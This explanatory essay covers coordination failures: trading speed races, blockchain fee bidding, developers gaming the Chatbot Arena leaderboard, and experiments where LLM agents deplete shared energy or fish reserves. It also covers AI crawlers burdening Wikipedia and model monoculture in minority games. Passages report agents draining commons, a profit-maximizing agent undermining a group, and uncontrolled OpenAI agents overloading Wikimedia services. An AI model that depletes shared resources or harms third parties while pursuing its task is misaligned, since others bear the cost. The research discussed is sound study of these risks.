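Holding auctions every tenth of a second weakens the race in two ways. First, a head start of 10 millionths of a second helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise the market maker has time to withdraw its stale quote. Second, if it doesn't withdraw the quote, the snipers' orders reach the same auction and compete on price. Several firms that each want to buy at £10.00 a share worth £10.02 will bid the price up towards £10.02, so most of the gain no longer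 goes to the fastest firm.

The largest real test went in the opposite direction, from batch auctions to continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held batch auctions every five seconds until it made the change on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with South Korean shares before and after the change. Market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders. Their other costs and profits fell, which offset part of the increase, but investors' trading costs still rose overall. In less frequently traded shares, the two effects cancelled out. Several measures of how accurately prices reflected information gave mixed results.

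Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) concludes that the same change was a success. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and finds narrower spreads, more stable prices and more displayed orders. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a large stake in continuous trading, though that doesn't make its comparison wrong. The change coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the result depends heavily on which other market is used to estimate what would have happened without the change. Both studies also have to measure a spread in the old auctions, which didn't have one in the usual sense. Indriawan and colleagues constructed theirs from the orders left over after each auction.

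Both studies find that trading volume rose after the switch. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, while Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably caused it. More volume is weak evidence of a healthier market if races can account for a fifth of it, as they did in London. On trading costs, the South Korean comparison seems somewhat more persuasive, because the researchers chose a country whose pandemic response resembled Taiwan's and repeated the analysis over several periods. Still, Taiwan's auctions ran every five seconds, fifty times the interval Budish and colleagues suggest, so the results don't show how faster auctions would perform.

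In the United States, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Each lasts 100 milliseconds, according to Global Trading's *Cboe Periodic Auctions Go Global*, the same interval as in the original proposal. Auction volume grew by 109% in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*, but from a very low base. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2025) reports a record of 1,000 auctions in one day that November, and an average trade of 210 shares for the month. One trade of that size per auction would total 210,000 shares, in a national market where a Cboe executive described 11 billion as a quiet day. Participating firms still need fast connections for the continuous markets, so this trial can show whether some investors like the auctions but not whether auctions end the race.

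Exchanges pursue their own metric, revenue, and the race increases it. Indriawan and colleagues point out that exchanges earn more when volume is higher, so giving up latency arbitrage would cost them revenue. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) adds that competition keeps trading fees low while exchanges profit from selling speed. In their model, this is enough for exchanges to keep the inefficient design even when a better one is available, although investors would gain from the change.

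### Bots that pay for a place in line

On a blockchain, contestants can buy priority more directly. A blockchain is a shared ledger that records transactions in blocks, and whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions. An early position in a block is valuable when the same asset has different prices on two automated exchanges, because the first to trade takes the difference.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documents the resulting contest on the Ethereum network. Bots watched for price gaps and rival bots' pending transactions, which were public, and repeatedly raised the fees they offered to go first. A bot that lost usually still paid something for its failed transaction. This resembles the race between two traders, except that the fees went to the people who assembled the blocks, so the money mostly changed hands instead of using up real resources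 as a microwave tower does.

Low fees can increase the waste. When a failed attempt costs a fraction of a cent, a bot can send a stream of transactions that each check for a price gap and stop if there isn't one, instead of waiting until it detects a gap. Flashbots, a company that studies these markets, reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such spam took up a large share of the capacity of several cheap networks while paying a much smaller share of their fees. This is the same problem as in the job queue, with bots in place of agents. Adding capacity doesn't necessarily relieve it, because that can lower fees and make more speculative attempts worthwhile.

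### Many entries on one leaderboard

AI developers have raced for high places on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public ranking. Users enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a statistical model that accounts for each opponent's strength. A high place brings press coverage and customers, so developers have good reason to care about it.

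Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased variants under code names and then published only one. Meta had 27 on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants took second place with the one it made public.

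Testing many variants raises the expected top score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose every variant has a true score of 1,200, and each measured score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A single entry will average 1,200, the best of ten about 1,215, and the best of 27 about 1,220. If every developer enters 27 variants, all their top scores rise by about the same amount, so nobody moves up on average. But a developer who enters only one now falls behind, like a trader who stops paying for speed.

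Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less reliable, since it reports a gain from private testing of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

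LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena noted that the simulated gains depend on an amount of variation that the researchers had assumed. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new users voted on the released model. It also said that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped.

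The operators are probably right that the larger simulated gains were too high. Their point about noise is weaker, because a developer can exploit noise by testing many copies and publishing the best. Fresh votes correct a lucky score, but a developer gets much of the publicity on launch day. The blogger Simon Willison similarly complained that the operators' first reply skipped over the problem of choosing the best score and quietly withdrawing the rest.

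Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and the operators were defending their own site. Singh and colleagues thought only favoured developers knew they could test many variants, while LMArena replied that anyone could and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. Opening private testing to everyone would answer the charge of favouritism, but it would also give every developer the same reason to enter more variants.

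Besides the chance of a lucky score, a developer who tests several different variants can learn which style voters prefer, which LMArena regards as a useful service. Whether this helps other users depends on how closely their tastes match the voters'. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the openly downloadable version to the site separately.

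Developers that enter more variants also collect more of the users' questions, which they can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, one variant collected 5.9% of the prompts and three collected 19.4%. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the live ranking.

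Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap how many variants each developer could test at once, perhaps at three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. All developers may test multiple variants, subject to the system's capacity, and receive the results privately. If they release a model after testing it, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. That should remove most of the reward for a lucky score, but developers can still release whichever variant voters liked best, and Arena still gives them conversation data from the tests.

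## How do careful users run down a resource they all depend on?

Fish that nobody catches this year can breed, so each crew's catch affects how many fish anyone can catch next year. Crews can therefore harm one another without ever meeting. In trading, by contrast, a stale quote is worth the same whether two firms chase it or ten.

The usual model of such a resource is logistic growth. If a stock has size S and its surroundings can support at most K, it grows in each round by

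rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate of a small stock with plenty of room. A small stock adds little because there isn't much of it to breed, and a nearly full one adds little because it has run out of room. Growth peaks at exactly half of K, where it equals rK/4.

Suppose four users share a stock with K = 100 and r = 0.4. At a stock of 50 it grows by 10 a round, so they can take 2.5 each for ever. If they take 3 each, they remove 12 a round, which is more than the stock can replace at any size. Starting from 50, it runs down like this:

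| Round | Stock at start | Growth | Taken | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 24.1 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

Little seems wrong even in round 5, when the stock still grows at 97% of its peak rate and everyone gets 3 units. But as the stock shrinks, it regrows more slowly while the users keep taking the same amount, and it falls from 28 to nothing in the last five rounds. By then each user has had 41.2 units. Users who took 2.5 units a round would pass that total in round 17 and could keep going.

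Taking an extra unit looks worthwhile to the user who takes it. Suppose 25 units remain at the end of a round, and four users expect to share whatever is there equally in the next. A unit left in the stock would grow to about 1.2. A user who takes it now gains 1 and gives up a quarter of 1.2, or 0.3, while the other three together lose 0.9 in the next round, which is a delayed externality.

The economist H. Scott Gordon showed in 1954 that crews competing in a fishery open to all use up the surplus it could have given them. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons", though Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that avoided it by making their own rules. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that in both Gordon's and Hardin's accounts, rational users deplete the resource. If rational users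 always do this, explaining the danger to them won't help.

### Forced by incentives, or a mistake?

The calculation for the extra unit assumed that the users would empty the stock in the next round. A user who expects to rely on the stock for a long time has more to lose. How much more depends on the *discount factor*, the weight a user gives to a unit in the next round compared with a unit now. At a discount factor of 0.95, receiving 2.5 units every round forever is worth 2.5/(1 − 0.95) = 50 units today, and at 0.90 it is worth 25.

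Suppose each of the four users must commit to taking either 2.5 or 3 units a round from a stock that starts at 50. The stock can meet everyone's demand for 31 rounds if only one user takes 3, for 16 if three do, and for 13 if all four do. The table shows how much one user's total supply is worth to that user today.

| Discount factor | This user takes | Worth if the others take 2.5 | Worth if the others take 3 |
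|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 28.6 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 48.2 | 30.3 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 28.9 | 22.9 |

At 0.90, the users face the same problem as Bill and Rose with their caps. Taking 3 is better in both columns, but if everyone does it, each ends up with 22.9 instead of 25. A fine or an enforceable limit would help, but teaching the users about fish biology would not.

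At 0.95 the game is a stag hunt. If the others take 2.5, a selfish user does best to take 2.5 as well, because the extra half unit isn't worth losing the stock in round 32. But if the others take 3, the stock will be lost anyway, and the user does better to take 3 too. The users need a reason to trust one another, or perhaps just a correct forecast of what the others will take, since overdrawing while the others hold back is a mistake even for a selfish user.

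At a discount factor of 0.8, each user's harvests are worth 14.3 if all four take 3, but only 12.5 if all four take 2.5. An equally impatient single decision-maker would also choose 3, so emptying the stock would not be a coordination failure, even if later users regretted it.

More general results are consistent with this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Gerhard Sorger, in which selfish users exhaust a resource if they are impatient enough. They also cite a 1993 paper by Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which selfish users can do worse than they might have even if they don't exhaust the resource.

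### Four AI agents and an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a shared stock for AI agents to manage. Four agents each run a household that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if a household stores all its spare power in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short every night, so the four together are 11 kWh short. They can request the rest from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and refills by the logistic rule. If the reserve can't cover all the requests, each household gets the same fraction of what it requested, and expensive grid power makes up the difference. An agent can also switch off up to 3 kWh of its household's demand.

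The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They explained that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, but they did not ask the agents to protect it or to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past choices, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

In the main runs, the households' need stayed at 11 kWh and only how fast the reserve refilled changed. Its peak growth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. At the two lower speeds, the reserve cannot meet the whole need indefinitely, but small savings would close the gap. Even at 9.17 kWh, each household would need to give up only about 0.46 kWh a night, less than a sixth of what it can switch off.

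Each run used four copies of one model, and each model had ten runs at each speed. The researchers measured the *reserve gap*, which is how far the reserve was below its half-full level at the end of each night, as a share of that level and averaged over the run. The average gaps were:

| Peak growth (need: 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
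| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents ran the reserve down when it couldn't cover their needs and otherwise left it in good condition. For each model, every run with peak growth of 10 kWh had a larger gap than every run at 11 kWh. The average reserve fell below half between rounds 8 and 12 at 10 kWh, and between rounds 5 and 7 at 9.17 kWh. At 9.17 kWh, the slowest growth, 29 of the 30 runs ended a night with the reserve practically empty. This first happened in round 14 on average for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT.

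The agents themselves lost out by draining the reserve. Keeping it half full would have meant going without about 44 kWh over the 24 rounds. Once empty, it stopped refilling, and the four households were short the full 11 kWh every night. For Grok's agents, that added up to roughly 100 kWh over the remaining rounds. They bought only about 28 kWh from the grid, so they must have covered most of the rest by cutting their use.

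In a separate check, the researchers restored a fast refill rate and raised the need to 16.2 kWh, again 20% above peak growth. The gaps grew to between 63% and 72%, so slow refilling was not the cause. When the researchers had the models reason for longer at the slowest speed, Gemini's gap fell from 45.5% to 10.2%, but the other two models showed no clear change.

### Were the agents impatient?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether self-interest alone explains the depletion by calculating what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do with the same reserve: a planner who sets a single policy for all four households, and four selfish users who each count only their own supply. Both could use only simple policies, such as always contributing, switching off or requesting the same fraction.

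With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner never let the reserve close a night below half in any of the main conditions. A single decision-maker would have avoided the depletion, which makes it a coordination failure. But the selfish users avoided it too, and ran the reserve down only when the researchers lowered the discount factor. At 0.90, their gaps at the two slower speeds were 35.6% and 58.2%, almost the same as Grok's. Gemini's gaps matched those of selfish users with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's matched those with one between 0.91 and 0.92. The researchers conclude that the agents behaved like impatient optimizers and that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion.

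The second conclusion is safer. If selfish but patient users can keep the reserve going, telling agents to look after their own households doesn't by itself make depletion inevitable. The researchers don't claim to have measured the agents' patience, and they acknowledge that weak planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

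A much simpler rule would also produce it: each agent stores its spare power, switches nothing off and requests whatever it still lacks. Ignoring wear on the reserve, four agents following this rule at the slowest speed would request an average of 1.11 times peak growth over the first 12 rounds, empty the reserve around round 14 and have a gap of about 58%. Grok's agents requested 1.11 times peak growth, emptied the reserve in round 14 on average and had a gap of 57.6%. They may not have been weighing the future at all before the reserve ran out.

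The check with fast refilling also suggests that impatience isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the discount factor that fits an agent at one refill speed should also fit it at another. But with fast refilling, selfish users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of 19.3%, less than a third of what any of the three models produced.

The calculation for selfish users may also have missed another stable outcome, because it looks for only one approximate equilibrium. It stops when it finds no change of policy that would improve a user's result by more than 5%. In the example with four users and a discount factor of 0.95, everyone taking 2.5 and everyone taking 3 are both stable outcomes. If the energy reserve has a similar second equilibrium, patient agents who expected the worst of one another could have reached it.

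Even if the agents really were impatient, that might have been reasonable, since they did not know how long a run would last. A perfectly patient agent that believed each round had a one in ten chance of being the last would also weight the next round at 0.90. An easy way to test this would be to tell the agents that the run would continue for a long time.

### Fishing with words

In an earlier test, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), the agents could talk. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave five copies of a model a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapsed for good if it fell below 5 tons. Two other versions used pasture and clean river water instead of fish.

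Restraint soon gives each agent in this lake a larger total catch. Five agents can each take 10 tons every month, or 120 tons over the year. If they take everything in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. Even an agent that took 60 tons that month while the others took 10 each would empty the lake and end up with only half of what it could have caught over the year.

Most of the models failed anyway. The best of them, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 46.7%, and many of the others never got past the first month. All these models are now far out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also found that letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and that models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents kept the resource going for longer.

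Adding a short warning to the instructions also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording, which is that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The agents sustained the resource significantly longer with the warning, even though it changed no payoffs, which suggests that many of the failures were mistakes. It is less clear what corrected them, because the warning both prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike and supplies a number that the agent would otherwise have had to work out.

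A group that corrects mistakes is still vulnerable to someone who wants more. Piatti and colleagues took a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months and added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit. With the newcomer present, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

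### Hundreds of agents

A user's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows, so large groups should find restraint harder. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this in groups of 4 to 256. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise a strategy for using a shared resource and then write it as code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using several synonyms for each. This produced 512 strategies of each kind per model, which the researchers could run in large groups without querying the models again.

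In each of 20 rounds, every player takes either a standard amount or twice as much from a shared stock. When the stock is full, half of it remains if everyone takes the standard amount, and it grows back completely, but if everyone takes double, nothing remains and the game is effectively over. Players see only how many others took the standard amount in the previous round, so they can't single anyone out for punishment.

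When the stock is full, a player who takes double gets 2 extra units. In a group of four, if the others hold back, this leaves the stock 16% smaller in the next round and reduces the player's own standard amount from 2 units to 1.69. In a group of 64, the stock ends up only 0.8% smaller, and the player's standard amount falls by less than 0.02 units. The player gains the same amount in both cases, but in the larger group almost all of the loss falls on other players.

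Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations, groups of four achieved 91% of the possible range of total payoffs, and groups of 64 achieved 15%. Users with collective strategies made up 56% of the population in the small groups and 19% in the large ones.

The small groups did well even though 44% of their users had selfish strategies. Most users had switched to Gemini, whose strategies kept the stock in good condition in groups of four, regardless of the mix of attitudes. This fits the energy reserve calculation, in which four selfish users could also preserve the reserve.

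Large groups sometimes did poorly even when every player used a collective strategy. With 64 players all using Gemini's collective strategies, the group achieved only about 50%, although Claude's and GPT's did well at every group size. When the researchers used the word "collective" instead of a synonym such as "altruistic", all three models wrote strategies for this game that were closer to their selfish ones.

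The collapse in large groups depends partly on how the simulation works. Its users care only about payoffs and switch models freely, its players have just two options, and one round in which everyone takes double permanently destroys a full stock. The researchers present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. Still, group size matters because of simple arithmetic that would also apply in better simulations.

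### AI crawlers on free websites

AI developers use crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, to collect training data and look up answers. A developer that crawls a site more often gets fresher data, but the site pays for the traffic. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went offline under the load.

Wikipedia's operator, Wikimedia, has published some of the most detailed figures. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other files had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. This is because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to its readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres.

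The pressure has continued since then. In April 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's draft annual plan (2026) described "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" and falling page views. In October, the Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It said this activity may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. OpenAI had failed to control those agents, so their requests don't show what ordinary crawlers do.

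Other operators describe the same trend. In February 2026, OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, complained that bots were harvesting its data on a large scale and raising its costs (heise online, *OpenStreetMap is concerned*). The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs a United Nations site for sharing data on crises, reports unprecedented spikes in web traffic worldwide, which it attributes largely to automated activity. It adds that bots have made it harder to tell how much people use open data.

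If crawlers used only bandwidth, the problem would be congestion, because a server recovers once the requests stop. But a site also depends on money and volunteer work, which, like a stock of fish, can be used up faster than they are replaced. Wikipedia finds many of its new editors and donors among its readers, and human visits have fallen by about 8% since 2024, according to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*. Wikimedia calculated that figure after finding that many apparent readers were bots. If people get Wikipedia's contents from a chatbot and never visit the site, crawling could slow the recruitment of editors and donors as well as add to the site's costs.

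So far the crawling has mostly hurt the websites, whereas the four households drained a reserve they needed themselves. AI developers benefit in the long term if Wikipedia stays accurate and up to date, but there is little evidence yet that their crawling has harmed their own products. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon now pay Wikimedia for access. *Mining the commons*, a 2026 commentary, accepts that such deals can look like overdue common sense but finds them uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared land for private gain. If more sites respond to crawlers by restricting access, people who never ran a crawler will lose a free resource too.

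## Do smarter or more similar optimizers coordinate better?

Similar optimizers coordinate well when they need to make the same choice, but badly when they need to make different ones. Two drivers who both learned to pull right for an ambulance will clear a path, but two vans that both follow advice to take the north bay will collide. The effect of greater capability is harder to predict, because a more capable optimizer can better work out what the others will do, but the others may be working it out in the same way.

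In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested people and 16 language models on both kinds of problem. Each player answered an open question, such as naming a city. Some players scored for any valid answer, some for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some for giving a different one. When scored for matching, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When scored for differing, copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

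The models' written reasoning often contained the right idea, to pick something obscure. They gave different answers more often when the researchers had them list many answers and choose one at random, or paired them with a different model. More randomness in the models' output also helped them differ but made them worse at matching.

### The El Farol bar and the minority game

Players in that experiment had no past rounds to learn from. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a problem in which players do have them. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar, which is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they will all stay home if they expect a crowd and all go if they don't.

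Arthur simulated this by giving each person a random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance fluctuated but averaged 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing. This balance depended on people having different rules, because if they had all held the same set, they would all have followed the same rule and the bar would have been packed or empty every week.

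*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduces the problem to the *minority game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or B, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player remembers which side won the last M rounds and has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible history. With M = 3, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. In each round, players use whichever of their own tables would have won most often so far. At best, just under half of the players can win, and a more lopsided split means fewer winners.

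In simulations with 1,001 players, the splits became more even as everyone's memory grew from six rounds to eight and then ten. When players with different memories competed, those with longer memories won more often, up to about six rounds. These results suggest that smarter players coordinate better. But Challet and Zhang also replaced the worst player at regular intervals with an exact copy of the best, and once copies filled the population, the result was "tremendous waste". When they instead changed one strategy in each copy at random, the splits became more even.

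Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, explain these results using the ratio of possible histories to players, 2^M/N. If each player has two strategies, the splits are most even when this ratio is about 0.34. Far below that, many players hold similar tables and make the same choice, so the splits are less even than coin flips would produce. Far above it, the histories are too varied for players to learn from, and the splits are about as even as with coin flips. For 101 players, the best ratio falls between a memory of five rounds (0.32) and one of six (0.63). A longer memory seems to help a crowded population mainly because it gives players more ways to differ.

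### What coin flips achieve

Coin flips are also a useful baseline for AI agents. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) suppose that N agents share a resource with C units per round, and each requests one unit with probability C/N. Average demand then equals capacity, but demand still sometimes exceeds capacity by chance.

With three agents and one unit, each agent requests the unit with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody requests it is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one agent does is 3 · (1/3) · (2/3)² = 12/27. Overload, where two or more agents request it, therefore occurs in the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9%. With four agents and two units, each agent requests a unit with probability 1/2. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, four have three requests and one has four, so overload occurs in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25%.

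These figures assume that the agents choose independently. If each requests with probability p and every pair of choices has correlation ρ (0 for unrelated choices, 1 for identical ones), the variance of total demand is

N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A large group has far more pairs than members, so even a weak correlation between members' choices matters. If Arthur's 100 people each go to the bar with probability 0.6, attendance typically varies by about 5 people either side of 60 when they choose independently, and by about 16 when their choices have a correlation of 0.1. Correlation also makes a safety margin much less effective. If everyone goes only half the time, more than 60 people show up in about 2% of weeks with independent choices, but in roughly a quarter of weeks with a correlation of 0.1.

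### Larger models at a small bar

Mori and Johnson compared language models, all now old, with this standard in 43 runs of three or four agents that could not communicate. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Agents flipping coins would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

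Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models did worse because they reasoned alike. But the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. The researchers acknowledge this. They also give no margins of error.

Their runs with three agents and one unit suggest that overload has a simpler cause, which is how often agents request the resource. The agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated, and no more alike than coin flips. Agents instructed to be optimistic still overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, about as often as three independent agents would if each requested it 80% of the time. Agents instructed to be cautious overloaded it in only 25% of rounds.

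The scoring rule also encourages too many requests. With four agents and two units, an agent that holds back gains a point only if all three others request. If four selfish agents choose independently and at the same rate, they reach a Nash equilibrium when each requests about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often than that, and only the larger ones did so more often.

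The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Mori and Johnson sort agents into three types by behaviour. Of the 20 agents in their four-agent experiments with large models, they put 19 into a type that joined in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. For overload to occur in 72.5% of rounds, agents would have to join in one in at least 54% of rounds on average. If both results come from the same runs, they can't both be right.

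Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, changed one feature of the population at a time. The main experiment had seven agents that shared between one and six units and ran on very small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019. Johnson compared five populations:

- agents that flip coins with probability C/N
- identical models that learn from their results
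- a mix of different models that don't learn
- a mix of different models that learn
- a mix of different models that learn and also form groups with agents that behave like them.

When capacity was below about half the population, the coin flips caused the least overload and the identical learners caused the most. Above half, the mixed populations that learned did best and almost never overloaded the resource. The crossover stayed near half with 11 and 15 agents. In this study, "sophistication" means variety, learning and grouping, not how capable each model is.

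Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the groups. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner. When one group requested and the other held back, demand was three or four units, which fits within a capacity of four but exceeds a capacity of two.

At high capacity, the agents that formed groups do better than the coin-flipping agents partly because they use less. With six units available, the coin-flipping agents request six on average and overload the resource in 34% of rounds. The agents that formed groups still request only three or four, so they avoid overload but leave much of the capacity idle.

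Johnson also reports that when there was only one unit, some agents won 84% of rounds, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of them. An agent also counts as winning if it holds back during an overload, so about nine in ten of those wins must have come from holding back.

### When a better model stops paying

A better model might still help the first few agents that use it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) works out when that advantage ends. In its version of the minority game, a share f of the players use a better model. The others lean slightly towards side A, which they choose with probability ½ + ε. The better model detects this lean and chooses side B with probability q.

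1. An ordinary player adds (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε to side A's lead on average.
2. A player with the better model takes q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 off that lead on average.
3. Side A's average lead per player is therefore 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.
4. While that is above zero, side A is usually the crowded one and the better model tends to win. It falls to zero when f reaches

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the threshold is 25%. In a group of 100, the 75 ordinary players add 15 to side A's lead and the 25 with the better model subtract 15. If the better model always detected the lean, the threshold would fall to 17%. A more reliable model therefore loses its advantage at a lower level of adoption.

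Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the agents with the better model take one another into account. If they all keep choosing side B, it becomes the crowded side, and they do worse than the players they used to beat. If they spread themselves over both sides, they can keep an advantage of up to 2ε/f, which shrinks as more players adopt the model and no longer depends on the model's reliability.

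Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent gained a point for winning a round and lost one for losing. The table shows how much more the Pro agents scored per round than the Flash-Lite agents.

| Pro agents (of 11) | Measured | Predicted if they move together | Predicted if they spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
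| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The Pro agents behaved as if they were moving together. Their advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, close to the 14% that the formula gives for the measured ε and q, but with so little data, the formula's result could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%. A group of 11 Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 points per round, while 11 Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26, about the same as 11 players flipping coins.

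This was a small pilot, with one pair of models, one prompt and at most three runs per condition. The single Pro agent's advantage was no larger than its margin of error, and the agent lost points overall. Six of 11 agents form a majority whenever they choose the same side, so any shared habit would have hurt them, even one unrelated to what the other players did. But the Flash-Lite agents were also copies of one model, and their choices were almost uncorrelated, so using the same model was not enough to make agents choose alike.

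Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number each round. This lowered the correlation among the Pro agents in two of three conditions, but it didn't restore their advantage, and few choices seemed to follow the number. In the model, a fixed amount of randomness only moves the threshold. To keep an advantage, agents would have to choose more randomly as more of their rivals adopted the same model, and they may have no way of knowing how many have.

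### Traders with the same blind spot

In a market, agreement can be useful, because a price should settle close to what the asset is worth. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each agent's trade into a part that moves the price towards the true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

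(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

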